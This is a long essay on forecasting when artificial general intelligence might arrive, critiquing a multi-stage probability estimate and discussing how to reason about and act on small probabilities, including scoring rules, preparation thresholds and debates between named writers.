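Yudkowsky's "multiple-stage fallacy" is splitting an event into many stages, giving each a modest probability, and multiplying them to get a very low one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves discuss a well-known example. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has already survived five such stages has a much better than 50% chance of surviving the sixth.

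One defender of the method pointed out that companies routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of people who complete each step towards a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the total. The defender wanted to see more examples of failure before condemning the method. But a company can count how many of the customers who reached one step went on to the next, so each factor is automatically conditional on the earlier steps. Forecasters have no such data for AGI. To estimate the chance that enough chips are built if AGI is cheap to run, they have to imagine a world with cheap AGI, and they can easily estimate the chance for the present world by mistake.

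Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this, and that their estimate for chip production would have been much lower if they had not assumed success in the earlier steps. But they seem to have adjusted too little. If AGI is cheap to run because it needs little computation, a workforce of AGIs also needs fewer chips. The highest requirements in their range come from training, but a system that needs less computation to run will usually need less to train too.

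Another fault is to require every step to succeed when success in one can make up for failure in another. A critic compared this to adding five random quantities and asking whether the total will be above average. It will be about half the time, but the chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32. Better algorithms can similarly make up for slower chips, and clever software can get useful work out of clumsy robots. One of the pair answered that their factors were conditional, but the critic replied that this does not help if the steps are not all necessary.

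The algorithms, fast learning, low running costs and robot control may also all result from the same progress. Another critic thought so, and added that this progress would help companies build chips and power stations, which would speed up progress further. In that case, if the first step succeeds, most of the others are likely to succeed too.

A chain of steps can also leave out how early successes help later ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI that falls short of their definition was unlikely to speed up the remaining work much before 2043. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, yet British output per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the eighteenth century. Chip-design software did not cause a jump in the number of transistors on a chip. They argued that even an AI that matched a clever person at the same cost might change little, because companies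 could already hire more such people for chip research but choose not to. New chip factories also take three to five years to build.

The argument about factories is strong, but the one about hiring is weaker. A company can't recruit and train ten thousand experienced chip designers in a month, but it could copy a program that many times if it had the computers. One critic considered automated research one of the most important factors in forecasting AGI. One of the pair suggested that they and the critic disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve itself, and the critic agreed. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-defined tasks, which favours the critic's view, but the estimate doesn't cover how fast anyone can build a factory.

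The last fault is a reluctance to call any step nearly certain. A cautious person may feel that no uncertain event should be given a probability above 80%. Applying that limit to every step in a long chain produces a very confident forecast of failure.

| Probability given to each of ten steps | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 60% | 0.6% |

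If ten required steps have an average probability of about 63%, the probability of all ten happening is just under 1%. One of the pair said in the discussion that the total was so small because they were uncertain about each step. He thought his critics were the confident ones, because they had to believe that almost everything would go well. He would be right if all ten steps were necessary, but if some are not, part of the uncertainty should have raised the total.

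The result is sensitive to moderate changes in the early factors. If each of the first five is 80% and the rest stay as they are, the product is

0.8^5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 12%

Leaving the algorithms factor at 60% and raising the other four early factors to 85% gives almost the same answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that getting even slightly above 10% takes extreme assumptions. But someone who believes that the early steps tend to succeed together would not find it extreme to give a step an 85% chance once all the steps before it have succeeded.

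### The dispute over derailment

The last five factors in the table are the chances of avoiding disasters and delays. Together they imply a 62% chance that something derails progress that would otherwise have succeeded. One critic argued that this figure was inconsistent with the first half of the table.

The estimate for war depends heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories made 92% of the most advanced chips in 2019. If the world had already increased chip production massively, as an earlier step requires, Taiwan would probably matter much less. Heavy regulation would also slow research on algorithms and chips, so it is less likely to have happened if those steps have succeeded. The critic also argued that if the first five steps have only a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, then in the rare cases where they are, they will probably finish just before the deadline. That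 leaves very little time for anything to derail them afterwards.

One of the pair replied that a derailment comes before transformative AGI. The first five factors give the chance of success if no disaster happens, and the last five give the chance that no disaster derails a world otherwise on course. This answers the objection about timing. He accepted the objection about Taiwan and said their figure might be too high because they had based it on where factories are today.

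The critic then pointed out that the model left out good surprises. An international race, an economic boom, or scientific breakthroughs from a brilliant but expensive AI could put slow progress back on schedule. If each of these has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. The new total is also about 14%, more than thirty times the original estimate. The critic admitted that making up decades of delay is harder than delaying progress that is barely on schedule. But even at 1% each, the total would be about 3%. The reply conceded that these possibilities had not been given any explicit probability, that including them leads to much higher numbers, and that it was "very reasonable to do so".

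The critic's percentages show that a total as low as 0.4% depends on whether a forecaster has listed every small chance of success. Adding a possibility with a 1% probability, which most people would leave out of a forecast, more than triples that total. None of the critic's percentages came from data, so they don't establish that the answer is 14% or 3%.

### The same mistake in reverse

A believer in early AGI can make the opposite mistake by listing routes to success. The chance that at least one of ten independent routes works, if each has a 10% chance, is

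1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

The routes are unlikely to be independent, so this is weaker support for AGI than it looks. Bigger language models, better reinforcement learning and teams of AI agents may all fail because they lack a reliable long-term memory. If every route needs that memory and researchers have a 20% chance of inventing it in time, their combined chance of success cannot exceed 20%, however many routes the believer lists. The critic's three good surprises are also unlikely to be independent. An international race could cause the investment boom, and the boom could pay for the expensive AI. If the three always happen together, the chance of at least one happening is 5%, not 14%.

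Counting scenarios is even less reliable. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe twenty futures without transformative AGI and two with it. Weighting them equally gives a starting probability of 2 in 22, or 9%. They point out that someone could as easily describe twenty futures with it and two without, and get 91%. The number of scenarios on each side mostly reflects how much effort someone put into imagining them.

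### Checking the assumptions in late 2026

In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI's algorithms were missing something fundamental, because AI still struggled with tasks such as driving and reading medical scans. In the more than three years since, single models have become capable in many fields, and Waymo's taxis drive around San Francisco with only remote help. The 60 per cent probability they gave to the necessary algorithms being invented by 2043 now looks low, even though AI's memory and judgement are still weak.

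The cost of running AGI is harder to check, because no system yet does all of a person's mental work. The best clue is OpenAI's figure of $2,400 a day for the median researcher's use of AI, or $300 an hour over an eight-hour day. That is twelve times the paper's limit, and the researcher still has to direct the work. But at 2023 prices, $300 an hour would buy only about a thousandth of the computation in the lower estimate for a brain, or about a hundredth if computing has become ten times cheaper since. Yet OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which suggests that AGI may need much less computation than the brain estimate implies. One of the pair had already said that he could easily be persuaded to lower that estimate somewhat, and that lowering it by a factor of ten to a hundred would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

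Growth in AI chip production is best measured in wafers. In early 2023, NVIDIA's AI chips used only about 20,000 wafers a year, around 0.5% of the most advanced production by one rough estimate, so the company could grow a great deal by taking capacity from phones and laptops. Spending on AI chips has grown rapidly since, but it doesn't show how many more wafers the factories make, because spending also rises when chips become more expensive.

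The current state of robotics doesn't justify raising the 60%. By the paper's arithmetic, a robot workforce doing a tenth of the world's jobs would need about 40 million new robots a year. In January 2026, Brooks knew of no home robot that could climb a single step. The factor for deliberate delay also looks reasonable, now that Anthropic's chief executive has asked the industry to slow down.

### Why the paper is not a dismissal

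Without its date, the title makes a claim that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reject. They expected AI to make enormous progress before 2043 and considered transformative AGI much more likely afterwards, with a 41% chance by 2100. The later deadline removes the requirement for fast learning, because a system invented in 2060 could train for thirty years and still be ready by 2100. It also leaves time to build factories and to recover from a war or a depression. They published this estimate partly to show that their method does not always produce a tiny number.

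The paper gives no figure for 2076, but a straight line between its two estimates puts the probability at about 24%. That is close to the 29% that the forecaster reached from past failure and the progress of deep learning. The paper's estimates are also for a harder event than AGI as defined here, which requires neither robots nor deployment. Using the paper to dismiss AGI within a lifetime would therefore require a reason to treat 24% as negligible.

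### Using a chain of steps safely

A forecaster using this method should write each factor as a question that states the earlier steps as given. Asking "Will chip production grow fast enough?" may lead her to think about today's chip industry. Asking "If AGI already exists and costs less than a worker to run, will companies build enough chips for it?" leads her to imagine investors who can see how much money they would make. She should also ask whether the event could happen without each step, and drop any step for which the answer is yes.

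She should then estimate the probability of the whole event by another method and compare the answers. Her earlier calculation gave a 16% chance of AGI by the end of 2041, about a year before the paper's deadline. That is forty times the paper's 0.4%, a large enough gap that she should explain it.

Part of the difference comes from the definition. Without robots and mass production of chips, the paper's factors give 1.4%, which is a little too high because training also needs chips. If she accepts the criticisms of the derailment factors and raises the chance of avoiding all five derailments from 38% to 80%, the total rises to 3%. For the total to reach 16%, the first three factors would have to multiply to 20%, compared with just under 4% in the paper. She could get there by keeping the algorithms at 60% and using about 70% for fast learning and 50% for cheap running.

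Her disagreement with the paper is therefore mostly about those two steps, and she can look for evidence on both. If she decides that 50% is too high a probability that the system will be cheap to run, she should lower the 16%. Her estimate for 2076 would fall by less, because a system that is too expensive in 2041 may well be affordable twenty years later.

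## When a probability is small enough to set aside

Some sceptics will follow all of this arithmetic and still put the probability of AGI by 2076 at 0.1%, or at zero. They may have an argument the forecaster hasn't heard. Before she can weigh it, she needs to know how much support such a low number requires, and whether the difference between 0.1% and 10% matters in practice.

### Zero, and numbers very close to it

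The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except a statement that logic alone makes true or false, such as 2 + 2 = 4. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a letter of August 1650 in which Oliver Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

The rule follows from the fact that evidence multiplies odds by a likelihood ratio. A probability of zero means odds of 0 to 1, and zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Lindley's example was the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives this a one-in-a-million chance would change her mind if enough astronauts came back with cheese, but if she gave it no chance at all, she would have to conclude that the astronauts were lying, no matter how many returned or what they brought.

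A sceptic can test whether his probability of AGI is really above zero by imagining that a company releases software that does the work of accountants, lawyers and engineers for a year, at lower cost. If nothing the software did could persuade him that AGI had arrived, his probability is zero, even if he states a higher one.

Cromwell's rule excludes only zero itself. One in a million satisfies it, and so does 0.1%, so the forecaster needs another argument against those.

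### Doubt about one's own argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, supply one. They ask what to believe after reading a careful report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's figure assumes that its argument is sound. A reader also has to consider the chance that it contains a mistake. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

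P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

For AGI, suppose the sceptic has an argument that yields 0.1% by 2076. He trusts it 90%, and would say 10% if it turned out to be wrong. His probability should be

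0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 0.09% + 1% = 1.09%

or about 1.1%. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the case in which he is mistaken. Sharpening the argument until it yields one in a million would therefore bring his total down only to 1%. He would do better to check the argument for errors.

The result depends on what he would believe without the argument. Three natural choices are 5%, 12% and 29%. The sceptic with three reference classes ended up near 5% after counting past failure, the 12% comes from Davidson's central value, and the 29% is the forecaster's figure.

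| Trust in an argument for 0.1% | 5% without it | 12% without it | 29% without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A forecaster at 29% would need to trust the argument about 97% before she could call AGI negligible. (A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so she might reasonably fall back on a number somewhat below 29%.)

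Few arguments about the distant future deserve that much trust. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Many papers with serious errors are never retracted, so the real error rate is higher. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time.

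An argument can fail in its calculation, its model or its background theory. Engineers lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error. One piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. American scientists who tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954 had a faulty model. They predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because the model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's background theory was incomplete. Before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the earth, he calculated from the flow of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which was more than a hundred times too low. Critics of the 0.4% estimate for 2043 accepted its multiplication but attacked its model.

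One analysis of whether a particle collider at Brookhaven could destroy the earth put the risk below two in a billion per year, after about thirty steps of reasoning. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the published risk. The analysis did have a gap, because it relied partly on the earth's survival so far, and nobody would be alive to notice if the earth had not survived. Two researchers pointed this out and corrected it after the collider had been running for five years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of a black-hole risk below 10^−40 at the Large Hadron Collider, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to support by itself.

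Doubt about an argument can move an estimate in either direction, but an estimate below 0.1% has very little room to fall. The same formula lowers extremely high estimates. Someone who has an argument for 99.9%, is 90% confident in that argument, and would otherwise say 29% should say about 93%. Estimates in the middle hardly change, because the error term that increases one in a billion a thousandfold raises 10% only to 10.0001%.

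Ord and colleagues also show how to justify a low probability. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three layers: black holes should evaporate; if they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and natural ones would then have stopped inside the earth or the stars long ago; and if both of those are wrong, the survival of very dense stars limits how fast a black hole could grow. The safety case fails only if all three layers do. If the AGI sceptic had two independent arguments for 0.1% and was 90% confident in each, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. If he would estimate 12% in that case, his overall probability would be about 0.2%. This calculation requires the arguments to fail independently, which "language models can't plan" and "language models can't remember" might not do, since a single invention could refute both.

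### Scoring 0.1% against 10%

Forecasters can compare the two numbers using the *logarithmic score*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

| | AGI by 2076 | No AGI by 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.1% | −6.91 | −0.001 |
| Forecast of 10% | −2.30 | −0.105 |

If AGI doesn't arrive, the lower forecast wins by 0.104. If it does, the lower forecast loses by 4.605, about 44 times as much. Let *p* be the true chance of arrival. The two forecasts have the same expected score when

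4.605 × *p* = 0.104 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 2.2%. The 0.1% forecast has the better expected score only if the true chance is below that. A forecast of zero would score minus infinity if AGI arrived, which is Cromwell's rule in another form.

Someone who believes 0.1% expects to get the best logarithmic score by saying 0.1%, so this comparison doesn't prove the sceptic wrong. It is more useful to a third person who can't decide between the two forecasts. If she thinks 0.1% is three times as likely to be right as 10%, her own probability is 2.6%, and of the two forecasts she should prefer 10%.

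The 2.2% threshold also depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score, another common choice, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so it penalises extreme errors less. Under that rule, the forecasts tie at just over 5%. The higher forecast has the better expected score under both rules if the probability is Davidson's central 12% or the forecaster's 29%. If it is 4.6%, the estimate of the sceptic with three reference classes, the higher forecast does better under the first rule but not under the Brier score.

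### When a small chance deserves preparation

A probability alone doesn't settle what to do. A jury that thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should acquit him, because courts try hard to avoid convicting the innocent, even if that means acquitting many guilty people. A hospital should keep a patient with chest pain under observation even if a heart attack is unlikely, because emergency rooms would rather observe many patients who turn out not to be having one than miss one who is. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, takes both examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas and concludes that, in general, the more disastrous an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

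In its simplest form, preparation is worthwhile when

probability > cost of preparing ÷ harm that preparing would prevent

Suppose a government could spend £1 million on a contingency plan that would prevent £100 million of harm if AGI arrived. The plan is worth paying for if the chance of AGI is above 1%. A retraining system that cost £15 million and prevented the same harm would be worth paying for only if the chance were above 15%. With a 5% chance of AGI, the government should pay for the plan but not the retraining system, and with a 20% chance it should pay for both. When the stakes are high enough, the threshold can fall far below 1%. Ord and colleagues calculate that, with 6.5 billion people alive, a collider's chance of destroying the earth would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million to keep expected deaths under a thousand.

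The formula uses the harm that preparing would *prevent*, which can be easy to miss in Price's slogan. A plan that wouldn't work is worth nothing, however terrible the event. The formula also keeps the probability separate from the policy's cost and effectiveness. People are tempted to quote a low chance of AGI when they dislike a policy and a high one when they like it, even though they actually disagree about its cost or whether it would work.

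Preparation also takes time. Suppose a measure needs fifteen years. If the government starts now, it will be ready by the end of 2041, and the forecaster gives a 13% chance of AGI arriving between then and the end of 2076. If the government waits ten years, it will be ready by the end of 2051. With the 13% spread evenly, there is about a 4% chance that AGI arrives between those two readiness dates. Waiting also gives the government ten more years of evidence, and it may avoid building the wrong thing. Waiting adds little risk when a measure takes six months to prepare, but can add much more when it takes twenty years.

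### The asteroid due in fifty years

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell imagined astronomers finding a large asteroid on course to hit the earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take. He was answering Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, and wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts a related scenario from his book, in which aliens email humanity that they will arrive in 30–50 years and get an out-of-office reply.

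The asteroid analogy shows that a distant date is a poor reason for doing nothing. It is less useful for deciding how much to do, because AGI differs from an asteroid in several ways. For example, astronomers know the asteroid is coming, whereas the chance of AGI by 2076 might be 12% or 29%. But even if the asteroid had only a 12% chance of hitting, governments would still start a programme, though perhaps a smaller one.

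An asteroid also brings only harm, while AGI might cure diseases. Delaying AGI could therefore lead to deaths, and a precaution that makes sense against an asteroid could be a mistake with AGI. Russell's partial answer is that people will not get the benefits if they fail to control the risks, but this doesn't settle how much delay is worth accepting.

The biggest problem with the analogy is that astronomers would know what they had to deflect, whereas an AGI safety programme in 1990 might have spent its whole budget on expert systems. Early work is most likely to remain useful if it doesn't depend on how AGI will be built, such as training people to evaluate AI systems.

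Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments stop trying to agree on when AGI will arrive and plan for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle without preparation. Defence planners already do this for a war over Taiwan, even if they think one unlikely. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish investments that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise and independent testing, from measures that make sense only on one timetable. Strict near-term safety requirements, for example, assume an early arrival.

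They also take seriously the harm that preparing too much can do. Badly designed regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors, block defensive uses of AI, and prevent an unknowable number of inventions. Almost any spending looks justified next to a catastrophe, so considering the stakes alone puts no limit on how much to spend.

Planning by scenario still requires probabilities. A government can't prepare for everything it can imagine, so when it calls a scenario "plausible", it is making a rough judgement that the scenario is likely enough to prepare for. But precision matters less. A planner who only needs to know whether the probability of AGI by 2076 is above 1% doesn't have to decide whether it is 12% or 29%.

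### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on probabilities of this kind. In the subtitle of their AI as Normal Technology essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accuse forecasters of laundering speculation through "pseudo-quantification". They accept that evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on, but governments have to set priorities and don't spend much effort preparing for alien invasions, for example. An insurer can price a policy because it has records of thousands of similar houses or drivers. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the pair's work, says they argue that AI risk estimates have no comparable foundation.

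The probability that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects is harder to estimate than the probability that AGI will arrive, because forecasters have at least some history of inventions to count and no record of human extinctions. But estimates for AGI also depend heavily on judgement.

How much the estimate's unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose the 12% could be wrong by a factor of three either way, so that the true figure lies between 4% and 36%. Anywhere in that range, the contingency plan with a 1% threshold is worthwhile and a measure with a 50% threshold is not. The unreliability leaves the decision open only for a measure like the £15 million retraining system, whose threshold falls within the range.

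Unreliable forecasts don't justify a very low probability either. Aryeh Englander, a reader, raised this objection in a comment on the pair's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He asked how, if nobody can forecast the risk, the two can be confident that restrictive policies are unnecessary and likely to increase it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This is a sensible way to find measures that people with different forecasts can support. As a strict rule, though, it would reject any measure that costs money and helps only if AGI arrives. It would do so however likely AGI became, which has the same effect as setting the probability of AGI to zero when judging those measures.

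The case against relying on weak estimates is much stronger for measures that are drastic or hard to reverse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic interventions based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse, and it favours resilience, meaning institutions that can absorb many kinds of shock. A policy that might do serious harm could be worse than doing nothing, and an unreliable estimate of 12% is a poor reason to take that risk. But resilience also takes time to build. The Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) expects organisations' slow adoption of AI to protect jobs, but concedes that it doesn't slow down an attacker, so defences against misuse have to be ready when the capability appears.

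### Tiny chances and false alarms

Philosophers use the term *Pascal's mugging* for cases where a tiny chance of a vast outcome leads someone astray. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. You doubt him, so he raises the reward until even a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting it seems to make the trade worthwhile. Anyone who decides only by multiplying probabilities by stakes can be exploited this way repeatedly.

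Price calls this worry reasonable and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. Ord and colleagues give the extreme example of someone who fears that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. With no known mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two fears cancel out. The mugger's promise is suspect for a related reason, because inventing a larger reward takes him no effort.

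A 5% or 12% chance of AGI is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. People buy insurance against much less likely events, and Rabi had good reason to object when Fermi called 10% remote. But 12% is only the chance that AGI arrives. Someone who thinks AGI would then have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing extinction puts the overall chance of that extinction at about 1 in 80,000. If she multiplies that by trillions of future lives, the worry about Pascal's mugging applies again. We don't need such reasoning to justify preparing for the changes in work, crime or security that AGI would probably bring.

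False alarms are a more practical problem. If officials prepare for AGI in 2030 and again in 2035 and nothing happens, they may ignore the warning in 2040. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (December 2024) replies with the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. She advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but he takes it and is fine. If he keeps raising the dose and she keeps objecting, she will look more foolish each time until he reaches the dose that harms him. Cautious warnings have to come before the danger, so most of them will seem wrong.

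This defends the doctor only if she admitted that the dose was probably safe. If she had said each time that it would almost certainly kill him, he would have good reason to stop trusting her judgement. Each safe dose is also some evidence about the next one. A forecaster can limit the damage by giving a probability and a date. If 2041 ends without AGI, the forecaster who began with a 29% chance of AGI by 2076 will not have raised a false alarm, because she gave it only a 16% chance of arriving by 2041. Her estimate for the remaining thirty-five years will be about 15%. The loss of officials' attention still counts against preparing, especially for measures that need a public emergency to justify them.

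### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, argues that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would change. He concludes that every possible future, including one in which AI destroys humanity, is only a distant possibility, and that "we should take the plunge". He also warns that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together, so people who think about AI for a long time tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

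Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, replies to Cowen. Alexander reduces the inference to two steps: the situation is completely uncertain, and therefore it will be fine. He then looks for a better argument in what Cowen wrote, and tests each version on the hypothetical case of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill humanity, so the base rate is low. Alexander answers that there is no base rate for alien starships, and that people can choose a reference class to suit their conclusion. A hundred major inventions have failed to kill humanity, but by his count about a dozen species in the human line each created a cleverer successor that replaced it. Or Cowen may be giving extinction a 1% chance because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes, but listing more kinds of friendly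 alien doesn't make the ship any safer. Finally, Alexander considers the rule that people should treat anything unproven as false. He recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors announced that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet done the studies.

Alexander's replies work just as well against "nobody knows when AGI will come, so it won't come in my lifetime", but they don't show that the probability is high. He adds that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. This rule fails for AGI because someone could be equally ignorant about arrival by 2036 and arrival by 2076, and giving both 50% would mean that AGI had no chance of arriving in between. Someone who doesn't know the date has to spread the probability over many years, as Davidson's method does.

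Cowen's warning about pessimism also holds despite the reply, but it concerns what AGI would do after it arrived. He expects AI to overturn most people's lives, so his view gives little support to the claim that AI will never matter much.

### When a very low number is justified

Small probabilities can still be reasonable. Ord and colleagues, citing Yudkowsky, note that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting chances below one in a million. A forecaster can defend a number that low when she has at least one of three kinds of support.

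One reason to set a probability aside is a known physical barrier. The chance that a company will sell a perpetual-motion machine by 2076 is far below 0.1%, because the machine would have to break a law that physicists and engineers have tested extensively. A missing technique or the failure of today's methods is not a physical barrier. Nobody has found a law that would stop software from doing mental work as cheaply as people do.

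A well-measured base rate can also justify setting a small probability aside. Lottery organisers can calculate a ticket's chance of winning because they know how many tickets there are and how they draw the winner. Experts put the annual chance of a very large asteroid impact at about one in a billion, and they can check such estimates against craters and surveys of the sky. A sceptic of AGI has far fewer cases to count, and would need about a hundred comparable fifty-year efforts without a success to get below 1% by Laplace's rule.

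A very low probability is easiest to justify over a short period. The forecaster's 16% chance of AGI in the fifteen years to the end of 2041 works out at about 1 in 4,500 for an average week, so someone can be more than 99.9% sure that AGI won't arrive by next Friday without having any theory of intelligence.
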